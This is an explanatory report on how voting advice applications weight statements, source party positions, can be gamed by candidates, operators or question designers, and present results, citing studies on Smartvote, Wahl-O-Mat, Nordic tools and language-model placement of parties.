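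*Designing Voting Advice Applications* (Isotalo, 2020) distinguishes weights set by users, by parties and by the tool's makers. User weights are the most common. StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat double the weight of statements that a user marks as important. Smartvote uses weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, and wahlkabine uses weights from 0 to 9. The 2019 tool from Hufvudstadsbladet, a Swedish-language Finnish newspaper, let users choose up to three statements to count for more after they had answered everything. Other tools let users pick whole topics, such as healthcare, and give more weight to the statements on those topics.

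Party weights reflect what a party cares about. Makers can derive them from the space each topic gets in the party's manifesto, as in the Belgian simulation, or ask experts. Makers can also set one list of weights for everybody, either by judgement or by using a computer to learn them from past users.

### What doubling does

The five-statement example from the first section shows how much the result depends on the arithmetic. The voter's differences from party A on statements 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4. The differences from party B are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 1, and those from party C are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The party with the smallest total is the best match.

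| Rule and weight | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block, no weights | 8 | **5** | 6 |
| City-block, statement 4 doubled | 12 | 8 | **7** |
| Squared Euclidean, no weights | 32 | 11 | **8** |
| Squared Euclidean, statement 5 doubled after squaring | 48 | **12** | **12** |
| Squared Euclidean, statement 5 doubled before squaring | 80 | **14** | 20 |

Under city-block distance, party B leads party C by one point, but party C is two points closer to the voter on statement 4. Doubling that statement's weight counts the two-point difference a second time, which puts party C ahead. Doubling a statement can change the order of two parties only if the trailing party is closer to the voter on that statement by more than the other party's lead.

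The last two rows differ only in where the weight enters the formula. If the weight multiplies the squared difference, statement 5 counts twice and parties B and C tie. If it multiplies the difference before it is squared, as in Smartvote's Euclidean formula, statement 5 counts four times and party B wins clearly. On Smartvote, a question with a weight of 2 therefore counted sixteen times as much as one with a weight of 0.5, although its weight was only four times as large. Under city-block distance, it would count four times as much.

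With the agreement count, doubling the weight of statements 4 and 5 changes nothing in this example, because no party gave the voter's exact answer to either. Party A stays first, even though the voter has marked as important the only two statements on which that party takes the opposite extreme.

Weights are also relative. A user who marks every statement as important gets the same ranking as one who marks none.

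Users usually choose a label such as "more important", and the makers decide which number it stands for. *Learning VAAs* calls the usual weight of 2 arbitrary, since it is hard to know what people mean when they say an issue matters more. Berdoz and colleagues replaced Smartvote's weights of 0.5 and 2, first with the weaker 0.9 and 1.11, then with the stronger 0.1 and 10. Among users who had weighted at least one question, this changed how often a party appeared among the top recommendations by up to about 15%. Centre parties gained when the weights were weak, while parties on the left and right gained when they were strong. This is probably because a moderate party does well by being fairly close to the user on every question, which helps less when a few questions dominate the result.

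### Important compared with what?

A standard warning in decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options when several things matter, is that an importance rating means little unless it refers to how much the options differ on the thing being rated. Someone looking for a flat may say that rent matters more than the view, but if every flat on the shortlist costs about the same, rent should have almost no influence on the choice.

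Analysts therefore use swing weights. They ask the person to imagine a flat that has the worst level of every feature found on the list, and to say which feature they would first improve to the best level on the list. That feature gets the highest weight, and the person rates the other improvements against it.

A VAA formula solves part of this problem. If all the parties gave the same answer, the statement can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. But the formula doesn't account for how much is at stake, so the gap between "agree" and "disagree" counts the same for a small rise in parking charges as for leaving the euro. The user's weight could correct this, but only if the user thinks about what the proposal would change. Someone who cares deeply about healthcare may mark a statement on hospital parking as "extra important" because of its subject, even though they would barely notice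 the outcome.

Asking users which topics matter to them makes this mistake more likely, because one rating covers both trivial and far-reaching proposals on a topic. A question closer to a swing weight would be "If you could get your way on only three of these proposals, which would you choose?" Hufvudstadsbladet's design comes close to this, since its users picked their three statements after seeing them all.

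### Hidden weights

The number of statements on a topic also acts as a weight. Suppose a tool has three nearly identical statements on immigration and one on pensions. A user agrees with party X only on pensions and with party Y only on immigration, and marks pensions as important. Under the agreement count, party X gets two points for pensions and party Y gets three for immigration, so the tool ranks party Y first even though pensions matter more to the user.

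Something similar could have happened in Sweden in 2022. In *The Nordic Theory of Voting Advice Applications*, Tikkala counted the topics of the 35 statements in the tool of SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, and listed the issues that Swedes considered most important in a survey that year. Healthcare ranked second in the survey but had only two statements, while taxes ranked twelfth and had seven. SVT let users give more weight to topics they cared about, partly to make up for the small number of questions on each. But even if a user had doubled the weight of healthcare, it would have counted as only four statements, against seven on taxes.

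Tikkala suggests that this mismatch may arise because parties often agree on the issues that matter most to voters, which makes it hard to write statements that separate the parties. If so, having few healthcare statements is partly justified, because the parties differ less on healthcare.

Statements don't have to be near-copies to have this effect. Smartvote's 2023 questionnaire contained clusters of questions on which users' answers had correlations of about 0.8. If two parties are at opposite ends of the scale on four such questions, one can measure the city-block distance from a user to each party and take the difference. If users' answers to the four questions were unrelated, this difference would vary between users twice as widely as it does on a single question (√4 = 2). With correlations of 0.8, it varies 3.7 times as widely (√(4 + 12 × 0.8) ≈ 3.7). About fourteen unrelated questions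 would produce the same variation.

Makers can compensate with weights of their own. Isotalo gives the example of multiplying each of two environmental statements by 1/2 and each of three immigration statements by 1/3, so that both topics count equally. But somebody must decide where one topic ends and the next begins, and whether the topics deserve equal weight. Also, if a topic has only one statement, a user who misreads it gets the whole topic wrong.

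Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlated answers automatically, but the version Berdoz and colleagues tested doesn't use the user's own weights. Users disagreed with the candidates it recommended on 21.6% of the questions they had marked as especially important, the highest rate of any rule in the comparison. Isotalo cites an earlier study in which Mahalanobis distance gave more accurate recommendations than the city-block and Euclidean rules, so its poor result on Smartvote may not hold for other tools.

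### When equal weights are good enough

A well-known argument for leaving out weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In 1979 he argued that when people predict an outcome by adding up several indicators, equal weights often do about as well as weights fitted to data. Universities, for example, can predict students' later success by adding up test scores and grades. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and if the indicators tend to rise and fall together, different weights produce much the same ranking.

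The result also applies to a VAA when a user's views line up with the parties' main divide. If the same parties are close to the user on nearly every statement, they stay at the top of the ranking whichever statements count double. Even when the statements are unrelated, moderate weights have little effect on the parties' relative distances from the user. If a user doubles the weight of five out of thirty such statements, and the differences between user and party vary equally on all thirty, the weighted and unweighted distances have a correlation of 35/√(30 × 45), or about 0.95.

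But even with a correlation of 0.95, many users can get a different top match, as the study of shortened sliders showed. If the formula squares the weights, so that the five statements count four times, the correlation falls to about 0.80.

Equal weights work least well for people whose views pull them towards different parties. If a voter wants higher benefits and less immigration, the weights may decide whether a left-wing or a right-wing party comes first. Equal weights also work poorly for someone who would never vote for a party that supports nuclear power, whatever else it offers. Dawes was also predicting outcomes that can be checked later, whereas a VAA is supposed to reflect what its user cares about. Equal weights could predict votes well on average and still misrepresent many users.

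### Weights learned from other voters

*Learning VAAs* proposes a system that learns its formula from past users' voting intentions. To see whether fitted weights improve predictions of the vote, the researchers trained the system on some users and tested it on others, with data from five countries in the 2014 European elections and from a Spanish tool in 2019. The table gives the share of users whose intended party ranked first in their results.

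| Data set | Standard formula (%) | Learned formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest match under the standard formula | 28 | 40 |
| Highest match under the standard formula | 64 | 70 |

The gain was between 6 and 12 percentage points in all six data sets. This seems to contradict Dawes, but the system learned the distances between answers as well as the weights, so the weights may account for only part of the gain. The system also learned from thousands of users, so its weights are less likely to reflect accidents of the sample.

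In the three countries for which *Learning VAAs* shows weights, nearly half of the statements got very little weight, while a few got much more. In England these few were about leaving the European Union, in Greece about leaving the euro, and in Spain about Catalonia. A statement can get a low weight even if voters care about the issue. Several related statements may share the weight of one issue, which would reduce the double counting described above, or the makers may have recorded a party's position wrongly.

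These weights are the same for every user, so they replace personal priorities with those of the voters in the training data. *Learning VAAs* suggests combining the two, for example by never giving an unmarked statement more weight than one the user has marked as very important.

### Whether users set weights, and whether it helps

Isotalo, citing Wagner and Ruusuvirta, reports that many users ignore the weights even when a tool offers them. Similarly, many people in the Dutch think-aloud study never noticed that they could leave out statements and recalculate. For these users, topics are weighted only by the number of statements on each. Wagner and Ruusuvirta concluded that VAAs mostly disregard how important issues are to voters, although most of the tools they studied let users set weights.

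There is little evidence on whether the weights people set bring the match closer to their later vote. *Learning VAAs* could not test this on the 2014 data, which lacked users' importance ratings, and it reports no known study comparing different ways of assigning weights. Research on voting in general gives some reason to doubt that the weights help. Robison and Leeper (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, describe the role of subjective issue importance in vote decisions as insignificant. People may not know which issues drive their choice, or they may report the ones that get the most news coverage.

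This means an application's maker can't assume a weighted match is more accurate. Weights could still be useful, since a voter may want advice that follows their priorities more closely than their past votes did. Smartvote's records include users' weights, so researchers could recalculate each match without them and count how many top matches change. To compare both versions with how people later voted, they would also need a survey after the election.

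### Nordic tools go different ways

In 2013, VAA researchers agreed on a set of principles, the Lausanne Declaration. It recommends letting voters indicate which issues matter to them, where applicable, by weighting statements or by choosing the issues on which the tool compares them with parties. The large Nordic media companies have followed this advice to very different degrees.

Of the five Finnish tools that Isotalo examined from the 2019 election, only those of Hufvudstadsbladet and the media group Alma Media let users set weights. The tools of the public broadcaster Yle and the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat had no weights in 2019 or 2023. Among the other Nordic tools that Tikkala compared, SVT's had weights, and so did one shared by the Danish newspapers Jyllands-Posten and Politiken. Users of the Danish newspapers' tool could mark each of its 20 statements as important, neutral or not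 important. The tools of the Danish and Norwegian public broadcasters, DR and NRK, had no weights.

NRK gave every statement equal weight in its formula because, it said, there is no definitive way to put one question ahead of another. But its 2021 tool used the parties' priorities to help choose which statements each user saw. After nine questions that everyone answered, it asked about the issues that mattered most to each party, starting with the party lowest on the user's provisional list and working upwards. It then asked questions on which the top two parties on the list disagreed, until one led by more than ten percentage points or the user had answered thirty questions.

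Helsingin Sanomat made the biggest change in 2023. Users first chose which topics to answer questions about, which in effect gave the other topics a weight of zero. A new algorithm then put more emphasis on statements about values and on the statistical connections between them. The newspaper argued that a candidate's values are a better guide than their position on a current proposal, because nobody can foresee the decisions a parliament will face. That may be true, but it is the newspaper's judgement, and a user who cares most about one specific proposal cannot overrule it. Tikkala also points out that the new method is harder to understand than adding up differences, although the newspaper published the source code.

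Berdoz and colleagues propose a simpler and stronger choice, in which users mark each statement as ordinary, ignored or a deal-breaker. Politools, the non-profit organisation behind Smartvote, was considering the idea. The strictest version excludes every candidate who gave a different answer from the user. If the voter in the five-statement example made statement 4 a deal-breaker, all three parties would be excluded, because none of them completely disagrees with it, as the voter does. A milder version excludes only candidates on the other side of neutral, which would leave party C. Users can predict the effect of a deal-breaker much more easily than that of a weight of 2, but one careless click could remove a party that suits them on everything else.

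## Where the parties' positions come from and how the match can be gamed

A distance formula assumes that the parties' answers are accurate, whoever supplies them. If a tool lists a party as supporting a proposal that the party would vote against in parliament, every user who supports the proposal gets too high a match with that party, and no weight or formula can correct this. Parties that answer for themselves have a reason to pick the answers that move them up the ranking, because they know voters will see it shortly before an election.

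### Asking the parties or reading what they wrote

A party that answers for itself, as on StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat, knows its policy best and can answer questions its manifesto doesn't cover, but it also has the most to gain from a convenient answer.

When experts work out a party's answers from documents instead, it is harder for the party to pick an answer just because it is popular. But manifestos are often vague and leave out what a party finds awkward, as Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Three sides of the same coin?*. Experts also know less about some parties than others, and their own political preferences may influence where they place a party.

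In 2006, Kieskompas introduced a mixed method that EU&I also uses. The makers ask each party to place itself on every statement and cite documents that support its answers. A team of experts compares these answers with its own judgements. Where the two differ, the experts ask the party for more evidence and try to agree on a final position. If the party doesn't reply or the disagreement remains, the experts decide. A party can therefore correct a mistake but can't simply claim a position. In 2019, 60% of the parties in Western Europe and 44% of those in Central and Eastern Europe took part. The experts alone placed the others.

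Tools that recommend individual candidates usually survey them, because there are too many for experts to research. About 85% of candidates filled in Smartvote's questionnaire in both 2019 and 2023.

### How far the methods agree

Nobody has a list of the parties' true positions to check these methods against, so researchers compare the methods with one another. Wagner and Ruusuvirta compared 13 VAAs in seven European countries with expert surveys and manifesto data. The VAAs' party placements agreed well with these sources on left-right and economic positions, but less well on immigration and the environment.

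On a larger scale, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues compared EU&I data on 411 parties in 28 countries, from the European elections of 2009, 2014 and 2019, with data from two other sources. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place parties on scales. In the Manifesto Project, coders assign each part of a manifesto to a policy category. The table shows the correlations between the three sources.

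| Dimension | EU&I and experts | EU&I and manifestos | Experts and manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Culturally liberal-conservative | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| European integration | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Manifesto data agree least with the other two sources, probably because they measure how much a party writes about an issue. Two parties can write equally about an issue and want opposite things. Scores based on relative amounts of text are also rarely extreme, so manifesto data tend to place far-left and far-right parties closer to the centre.

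Ferreira da Silva and colleagues conclude that EU&I's positions are reliable. A correlation of 0.75 is high for this kind of data, but it still allows a typical gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between the two placements of a party (√(2 × (1 − 0.75)) ≈ 0.71). The comparison also uses averages over several statements, so errors on single statements can cancel out, which they can't do when a VAA compares answers statement by statement. EU&I relies on experts too, so the two sources may share some mistakes.

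It is unclear whether involving the parties makes the positions more accurate. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that EU&I was closer to the expert survey for parties that had placed themselves. *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe* (Gatti 2026) found no such effect, though it used a different measure. Gatti calculated how far 60 parties in 12 countries were from their own voters in 2014, once with EU&I and once with the expert survey. The two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.72 on European integration, 0.44 on immigration and only 0.27 on the environment. Some of this disagreement must come from the voter data, which also differed between the sources. But the sources also diverged more for parties the experts disagreed about, which suggests that some parties are hard to place by any method.

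### Candidates who differ from their party

A party-level tool treats all of a party's candidates as sharing its positions. Germann, Mendez and colleagues (2025), in *Improving issue representation with candidate-level voting advice applications*, tested what happens when a tool doesn't. Their VAA, MyVoteChoice, ran before the 2021 Welsh parliamentary election, in which people voted once for a local candidate and once for a party. The researchers asked party headquarters and 309 local candidates to respond to the same 28 statements. Only 85 candidates (28%) responded, so the tool used the party's answers for the rest.

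The candidates' answers correlated with those of their party at about 0.60 on average. The rankings of candidates and parties correlated much more strongly, at 0.90, but for 30% of users the closest candidate did not belong to the closest party.

MyVoteChoice randomly showed about 10,000 users either the candidate ranking or the party ranking first, then asked how likely they were to vote for each major party's local candidate. About 63% of those who saw the candidate ranking preferred the candidate closest to them on policy, compared with 60% of those who saw the party ranking. The difference was six percentage points for candidates who had answered the survey themselves and close to zero for those who had not. Users saw names and photos for both groups of candidates, so the effect seems to come from the candidates' own positions. The researchers asked about voting intentions right after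 the advice, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

Candidate-level tools take more work, since the makers have to find contact details, send reminders and produce separate results for each district. They also need candidates to cooperate. Smartvote probably gets many more responses than MyVoteChoice because it has run since 2003 and a large share of Swiss voters use it. That popularity also gives candidates a stronger reason to answer strategically.

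### Letting a language model place the parties

A language model could do the reading much more cheaply than experts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, to infer 15 UK parties' stances on a set of policy questions from the most relevant paragraphs of their 2024 manifestos. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) uses a panel of models from three companies to score what parties wrote about the environment before the 2024 European elections. A panel makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, although the models may share some errors.

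Models do much worse at some tasks when they have to rely on memory. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasized various issues, and checked the answers against Manifesto Project data. In 58.1% of comparisons among four parties, the models correctly named the one that emphasized the issue most. Always naming the same party would have been right in 22.2%. When the models placed a single party on a four-level scale, only 22.4% of their answers were exactly right, while always giving the lowest level would have been right 37.9% of the time.

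A VAA needs each party's answers, and the order of the parties doesn't provide them. If one party wants more welfare spending than another, both could still support a particular increase, or both could oppose it. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels in the prompt, the models placed 95.6% of the parties correctly. The models could therefore use the scale, but the result doesn't show how well they would read a manifesto, because the prompt contained the answer.

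Models may estimate parties' positions more easily than their emphasis on issues. Attia and Chudziak cite a 2025 study by Di Leo and colleagues in which models given only the parties' names placed them close to where expert surveys did. They also cite a 2025 study by Caliskan and colleagues, which found that models place extreme parties too close to the centre. This error would help those parties get matches under Euclidean distance, for the same reason that candidates gain by softening their answers. Parties could also write their websites and manifestos to influence where models place them, which would also affect chatbots that give voting advice.

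### Eleven ways to tilt Smartvote

Berdoz and colleagues used Smartvote data from the Swiss elections of 2019 and 2023 to estimate how much someone could gain by manipulating the tool. They considered manipulation by candidates and their parties, by the platform's operator, and by the people who write the questions. The table lists the eleven weaknesses they identified and the largest gain in visibility they found for each. The ratings of likelihood and impact are the researchers' own judgements.

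| Adversary | Method | Largest gain (%) | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and parties | Put up more candidates | 345 | Medium | High |
| Candidates and parties | Calculate the answers that appear most often in results | 259 | Low | High |
| Candidates and parties | Soften answers | 248 | High | High |
| Candidates and parties | Fill a list with candidates who give similar answers | not measured | Low | Low |
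| Platform operator | Choose how to break ties | 210 | Medium | Medium |
| Platform operator | Change the matching rule | 105 | Medium | Medium |
| Platform operator | Change the values of the weights | about 15 | Low | Low |
| Platform operator | Change the order of the questions | 6 | Low | Low |
| Platform operator | Change how distances become percentages | not measured | Medium | Low |
| Question designers | Pick questions that favour a party | 261 | Low | High |
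| Question designers | Add questions similar to a favourable one | not measured | Medium | Medium |

A gain of 248% means appearing about three and a half times as often as before. The figures are best cases, and some are for single candidates while others are for whole parties, so they aren't directly comparable.

The 105% figure for the matching rule is the increase in the Swiss People's Party's share of recommendations, from 4.4% under Mahalanobis distance to 9.0% under the rule that Smartvote used until 2010. But no tool in the comparison uses Mahalanobis distance. Among the rules that real tools have used, the largest change for any of the eight largest parties is 74%, for the small Evangelical People's Party.

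Deliberately selecting questions can tilt the results much more than unintended effects of editing. Berdoz and colleagues searched Smartvote's 75 questions for the sets that most favoured each party in the canton of St. Gallen. With its best 12 questions, the Green Party appeared in 120% more recommendations, and the largest gain for any party was 261%. An operator could tilt the results less by reordering the questions, since about 87% of users still answer the last one, compared with 96% for the first.

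Matching can favor some candidates even when nobody tries to game it. Smartvote ranked tied candidates alphabetically by last name, which hurt those with names late in the alphabet. The number of candidates a party puts up also matters. Suppose one party has 36 candidates and another has 108, and a user who is about equally close to all of them sees 36 names. About 27 of those names will come from the party with 108 candidates. In Zurich, parties that put up more candidates relative to their votes received more recommendations relative to their votes.

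### The artificial candidate

To see how often a single candidate could be recommended, Berdoz and colleagues used a computer to create an artificial candidate for each canton. The program randomly changed the candidate's answers, searching for the combination that would place the candidate among the top recommendations for the most users. In every canton, the artificial candidate appeared in more than half of all top recommendations. In Zurich the figure was 53%, compared with 25% for the most visible of the 1,029 real candidates. The gain of 259% comes from Jura, where the artificial candidate reached 60% and the most visible real one 17%.

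A real candidate would need to know how some users will answer, but a small sample can be enough. With the answers of only 1% of Zurich's users, about 1,000 people, the program still produced a candidate who reached 52%. A party could run an opinion poll of that size. In smaller cantons, 1% of users was too few. In Ticino it was about 50 people, and the resulting candidate appeared less often than the most visible real one.

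The artificial candidate in Zurich chose either end of the scale on only two of the 75 questions. This suggested a simpler strategy that needs no data about voters.

### Why softer answers pay

A candidate can soften their answers by changing every "yes" to "rather yes" and every "no" to "rather no". Suppose half the voters answer 0 ("no") to a question and the other half answer 100 ("yes"). A candidate who answers 100 has an average squared distance of (0² + 100²)/2 = 5,000 from them. If the candidate moves to 75 ("rather yes"), this falls to (25² + 75²)/2 = 3,125, while the average absolute distance stays at 50. Softening therefore improves the candidate's match on average under Euclidean distance and makes no difference under city-block distance.

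But visibility depends on rank, which average distance doesn't capture. If users see only one name, a candidate who is second closest to every user has an excellent average distance but is never recommended. Getting closer to users who would still rank the candidate 500th doesn't help. Softening affects visibility only through users who might place the candidate near the top.

The next table shows how a candidate's distance on one question changes when they move from 100 to 75.

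| User's answer | Change in absolute distance | Change in squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +25 | +625 |
| 75 | −25 | −625 |
| 25 | −25 | −3,125 |
| 0 | −25 | −4,375 |

When a candidate who has answered every question strongly softens every answer, the squared distance to a user who answers only 0 or 100 falls seven times as much on each disagreement as it rises on each agreement. Softening therefore brings the candidate closer to the user unless the two agree on more than seven-eighths of the questions. Few users agree that much with anyone, so under Euclidean distance, softening can help even with a candidate's most likely supporters.

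Under city-block distance, softening brings the candidate closer to a user only if the user shares the candidate's exact answer on fewer than half of the questions. If all users answered 0 or 100, softening would move the candidate closer to opponents and further from supporters. But many users choose "rather yes" or "rather no", and softening brings the candidate closer to them on those questions. This probably explains why Berdoz and colleagues found that softening also helps the candidate under city-block distance, though much less.

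How much a party gains by softening also depends on its rivals. The parties' shares of recommendations always add up to 100%, so they can't all gain. If every party softened, much of the advantage would disappear, and users could no longer tell firm commitments from mild preferences.

### Which rules resist manipulation

Berdoz and colleagues recalculated the 2023 recommendations under seven rules. For each rule, they estimated how a party's visibility would change if all its candidates softened their answers, or if all gave the strongest possible ones. The table shows the average change, weighted by vote share. It also shows how much the eight largest parties' visibility differs, on average, from the median under the other six rules.

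| Rule | Softer answers (%) | Stronger answers (%) | Difference from other rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | +207 | −71 | 23.0 |
| City-block distance | +46 | −50 | 14.3 |
| Angular rule | −27 | −13 | 4.1 |
| Agreement count | −36 | −4 | 3.6 |
| Hybrid (EUVox) | −55 | −12 | 5.3 |
| Smartvote's rule until 2010 | −81 | +27 | 15.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +305 | −69 | 29.2 |

Neither strategy helps a party on average under the angular rule, the agreement count or the hybrid. Smartvote's old rule, which gave a bonus for shared strong opinions, rewarded exaggeration.

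The last column, which the researchers call a measure of bias, only shows how unusual a rule's results are compared with the other rules'. If most of the rules favoured the same parties, a fair rule would look biased. The columns on softer and stronger answers don't have this problem, because they compare each rule's results with other results from the same rule.

The agreement count resists both strategies, but it did badly on the questions that users had marked as important. Berdoz and colleagues consider either city-block distance or the angular rule a good replacement for Euclidean distance. Smartvote has since chosen city-block distance, which is easier to explain than the angular rule, but candidates can still gain from it by softening their answers.

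### Whether parties really do it

There is less evidence that candidates and parties answer strategically than that doing so would work. Wagner and Ruusuvirta warned of the risk in 2012. That year, the makers of StemWijzer launched StemmenTracker, which places parties by their votes in parliament, after concerns that parties were adjusting their answers and even their manifestos to attract more users. Ilmarinen and colleagues compared politicians' public answers in VAAs with confidential ones, and Gatti cites their research as a sign that strategy may influence the answers.

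In Finland, Isotalo developed a method that maps how close candidates' answers are to one another and can help detect parties that guide their candidates' answers. A cluster of nearly identical answers is only a warning sign, since people in the same party often agree.

Comparing answers with later votes has a similar limitation. Coscia's *Is What Politicians Do Similar to What they Say?* describes a study of how Danish politicians' VAA answers relate to their votes in parliament. The study's title refers to a "disconnect" between the two. A politician who votes against an earlier answer may never have meant it, or may be following party discipline or a coalition deal.

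*Who Do Local Politicians Respond To?* describes an experiment that can separate these explanations better. Before Denmark's 2025 local elections, Tromborg and Seeberg told randomly chosen candidates what their voters or their party thought about one question in a VAA that more than half the electorate used. If these candidates answer differently from the others, the information must have influenced them. The researchers also asked the candidates the same questions in a confidential survey, which can show whether a candidate's private opinion differs from the public one.

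### Safeguards

Requiring evidence makes it harder for a party to invent a position. EU&I shows every user the sources behind each party's answers. This works well against a party that claims the opposite of its policy, but less well against one that softens its answers, because a manifesto seldom shows whether a party agrees "completely" or just agrees.

Smartvote generally doesn't let candidates change their answers once voters can see the questionnaire. In 2023 it made exceptions for 17 candidates who had made clear errors. The rule stops candidates from adjusting their answers to match their rivals', but not from softening their positions from the start. Publishing the answers may discourage some candidates from doing that, since Swiss voters have come to treat Smartvote profiles as election promises.

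Publishing the formula lets outsiders check the operator's work, but it also lets candidates work out which answers raise their match scores. Keeping it secret would remove the main check on the operator and do little to prevent gaming, because candidates can easily guess that softer answers help.

Independent panels can guard against biased questions. Smartvote's team collected more than 1,500 proposals for its 2019 questionnaire, and academics and selected users checked the draft. But the same organisation, Politools, chooses the questions and runs the platform. A panel would be a stronger check if it also saw how each draft set of questions affects the parties' visibility, which it can't tell from reading the questions one by one.

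Berdoz and colleagues suggest several further changes, though they stress that these need more testing. A tool could limit how many candidates from one party it recommends, break ties at random and vary the order of the questions. It could also show how far a candidate's answers are from the party's average, which might expose a single candidate who softens their answers, but not a party whose candidates all do so together, because the average would move with them.

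Their most direct remedy for softening is to let candidates answer only "yes" or "no" while users keep all four options. Candidates with real reservations could then no longer express them. But on such questions, and without weights, the operator would no longer have to choose between city-block and Euclidean distance, because both would always rank the candidates in the same order. Whatever the user's answer, switching a candidate's answer between "yes" and "no" changes the squared distance by exactly 100 times as much as the absolute distance.

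## What the result page shows and what a match leaves out

After a tool scores every party, its makers must decide how to display the scores. If a user's two closest parties score 64.5% and 63.2%, the page could name a single winner or draw two bars of almost equal length. Both displays are accurate, but someone who sees only the winner has no reason to look at the runner-up.

### How people read the formats

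Most result pages combine several formats. *Exploring Their Options?* (Jensen, Isotalo and Tromborg, 2026) examines a Danish newspaper's tool that puts the best match at the top, above a row of the five closest parties and a row of the five furthest. The tool covers 12 parties, so two in the middle don't appear. Clicking on a party opens a profile with its answer to every statement, and another button opens the party's written reasons. According to a bpb guide, an older Wahl-O-Mat page let users compare up to three parties side by side and sorted the statements by whether those parties agreed fully, partly or not at all.

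For *Empowering Citizens in the Digital Age*, Bruinsma ran an online experiment that asked users about several kinds of result graphic. Users had difficulty with some basic tasks and differed in how they interpreted popular graphics. This fits the Dutch think-aloud study, in which nearly everyone understood a ranked list but more than a third of users did not understand a political map.

Two-axis maps, the format users find hardest to read, may also be the most persuasive. *Visualizing Opinion Space in Voting Advice Applications* (Verboom, Mchedlidze and colleagues) cites an unpublished study in which Harks compared them with bar charts and spider graphs and found that the maps influenced vote intention most.

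Verboom and colleagues tested whether a different kind of map would work better. They randomly assigned 382 people in the Netherlands to one of three result pages. The first copied the Kieskompas map, with its left-right and progressive-conservative axes and switches for leaving out whole topics. The second kept the map but replaced the switches with a slider for each of the 30 statements, so that users could change an answer and watch their dot move. The third kept the sliders but used a map without axes, on which a computer had placed 37,083 earlier Kieskompas users so that people with similar answers were close together, and had coloured the clusters.

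| Result page | Perceived knowledge (1–5) | Correct guesses of parties' answers | Ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-axis map, topic switches | 3.59 | 6.39 | 4.42 |
| Two-axis map, sliders | **3.68** | **6.74** | **4.58** |
| Map without axes, sliders | 3.43 | 6.14 | 4.43 |

The last two pages differ only in the map, so comparing them isolates its effect. The map without axes did worse on all three measures, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct guesses runs from −1.19 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero, and this map was not clearly worse than the original Kieskompas page.

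To measure the page's effect on vote choice, the researchers asked people whether the tool had changed their preference. They found no evidence of an effect, but with about 127 people per group, the researchers could have missed a considerable one.

Users of the map without axes were more likely to describe their position by the parties or opinions they were close to, and less likely to use ideological terms. Verboom and colleagues think such a map could encourage a less biased understanding of politics. But people looking at a map labelled "left" and "progressive" will naturally use those words, so the answers may show only that people repeat the labels they see.

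### What people look at after the advice

Jensen and colleagues recorded the clicks of 1,011 Danes to find out what people do once they have their result. A survey company had recruited the participants to match the population by gender, age, region and education. They had to stay on the result page for at least 30 seconds and open at least one party's profile before they could continue.

Of these users, 72.5% opened only the one profile they had to. Just over half of that group, about 38% of the whole sample, chose the party they had planned to vote for. In total, 55% of the sample opened their own party's profile. The other 45% include undecided people, who had no party of their own to check.

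The typical user spent 40 seconds on party profiles. The median was 36 seconds for people who opened one profile, 58 seconds for those who opened two and 87.5 seconds for those who opened three. The median time to answer the 18 statements was 144 seconds, or eight seconds each.

According to the *Supplementary Material for “Exploring Their Options?”*, 47% of users did not open the profile of their top match. Only 19% of the sample had already planned to vote for that party, so more than a quarter had no such plan and never looked at the party's answers. Only 12% opened any party's written reasons, and 14% marked a statement as important. But 60% of those who opened several profiles looked at parties from both the left and the right.

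How sure people were of their vote made some difference to what they did:

| Certainty before using the tool | Mainly wanted to find out whom to vote for (%) | Opened several profiles (%) | Opened written reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 46 | 30 | 11 |
| Had a party, not at all certain | 36 | 41 | 18 |
| Had a party, quite certain | 22 | 27 | 10 |
| Had a party, very certain | 13 | 23 | 12 |

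People with a shaky preference explored the most, though there were only 100 of them. Undecided users were the most likely to want an answer, but they explored only slightly more than average.

Jensen and colleagues consider their figures conservative, because they paid participants for completing the survey, not for exploring. But the study also made everyone discover the profiles, and participants knew the researchers were recording them, which may have encouraged clicking. About 37% of participants had never used a VAA before, and they may behave differently from people who seek one out.

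Tracking from real tools also suggests that many people see only what the result page shows first. *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?* (Germann, Mendez and Gemenis, 2023) reports that about two-thirds of the users studied opened none of the alternative results, one of which showed how people with similar answers planned to vote.

### Near-ties that look like clear winners

A small lead can depend on a single answer. Without extra weights, a party can score at most 76 points on Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements. If a user switches from "agree" to "disagree" on one statement, a party in favour loses two points and a party against gains two. The gap between them changes by four points, or 5.3 percentage points, which is enough to reverse any smaller lead. StemWijzer's shootout of extra statements applies only to leads below 5%. With thirty statements, it covers a lead of one statement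 (3.3%) but not a lead of two (6.7%), even though one changed answer can turn a two-statement lead into a tie.

*It Takes So Little to Change So Much* (Astante, Sinatra and Sekara, 2026) examines the robustness of a Danish voting advice algorithm.

Exact ties are also common. Thirty unweighted statements allow only 31 different scores under the agreement count. If the scores of 12 parties fell among these at random, nearly one user in five would have a tie for first place. A page that lists tied parties alphabetically, as Smartvote did with candidates, puts one of them on top because of its name. Random order is fairer to the parties, but two people with identical answers could then see different winners. Showing the tied parties as joint first avoids both problems.

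A page could handle near-ties similarly by recalculating the result with each statement left out in turn and listing every party that came first at least once. In the five-statement example, party C wins under Euclidean distance unless the tool drops statement 4, in which case party B wins. The page could show both parties and name the statement that decides between them, so that the user knows which answer to reconsider. The Zurich experiment with certainty displays suggests that users are unlikely to detect false certainty on their own.

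### The Wahl-O-Mat court case

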